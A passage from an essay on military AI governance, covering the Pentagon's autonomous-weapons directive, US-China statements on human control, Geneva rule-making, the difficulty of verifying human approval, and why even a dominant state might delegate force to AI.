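The American rules on autonomous weapons leave commanders considerable freedom. The Pentagon's directive, revised in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every attack. Senior officials must review and approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest.

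Rivals can agree in principle to keep people in charge. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

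The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. "Taking part" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a general plan for a campaign.

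Agreement among many countries is at an even earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). So if one country keeps human approval and another drops it, these rules don't yet protect the first.

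Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. A proper check would require code and combat records that armies want to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman think that general controls on military AI are unlikely to succeed for this reason. They are more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence, because the data centres it would need are hard to hide.

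In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. This could show inspectors which systems to examine, but they would still have to find out whether anyone was supervising those systems.

### Reasons to delegate without a rival

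A state that no other state could threaten would still have reasons to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cost less than human officials and would be less likely to refuse orders. AI could also let the state fight weaker opponents while risking fewer of its own people, which might make wars easier to start. And the state might run short of people to supervise, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1949.

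A dominant state would still face some threats even if it had no rival states. Fearon worries less about AI helping one great power defeat another than about it helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons or turn a society against itself. A dominant state might respond with automated surveillance and policing, and argue that waiting for human approval would give an attacker time to act.

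A dominant state would at least have more freedom to refuse to remove human oversight. Truman used that freedom in 1948, when only the United States had atomic weapons and he refused to transfer them to the military. But he did so under a law that gave custody of the weapons to civilians, and with an election a little over three months away.
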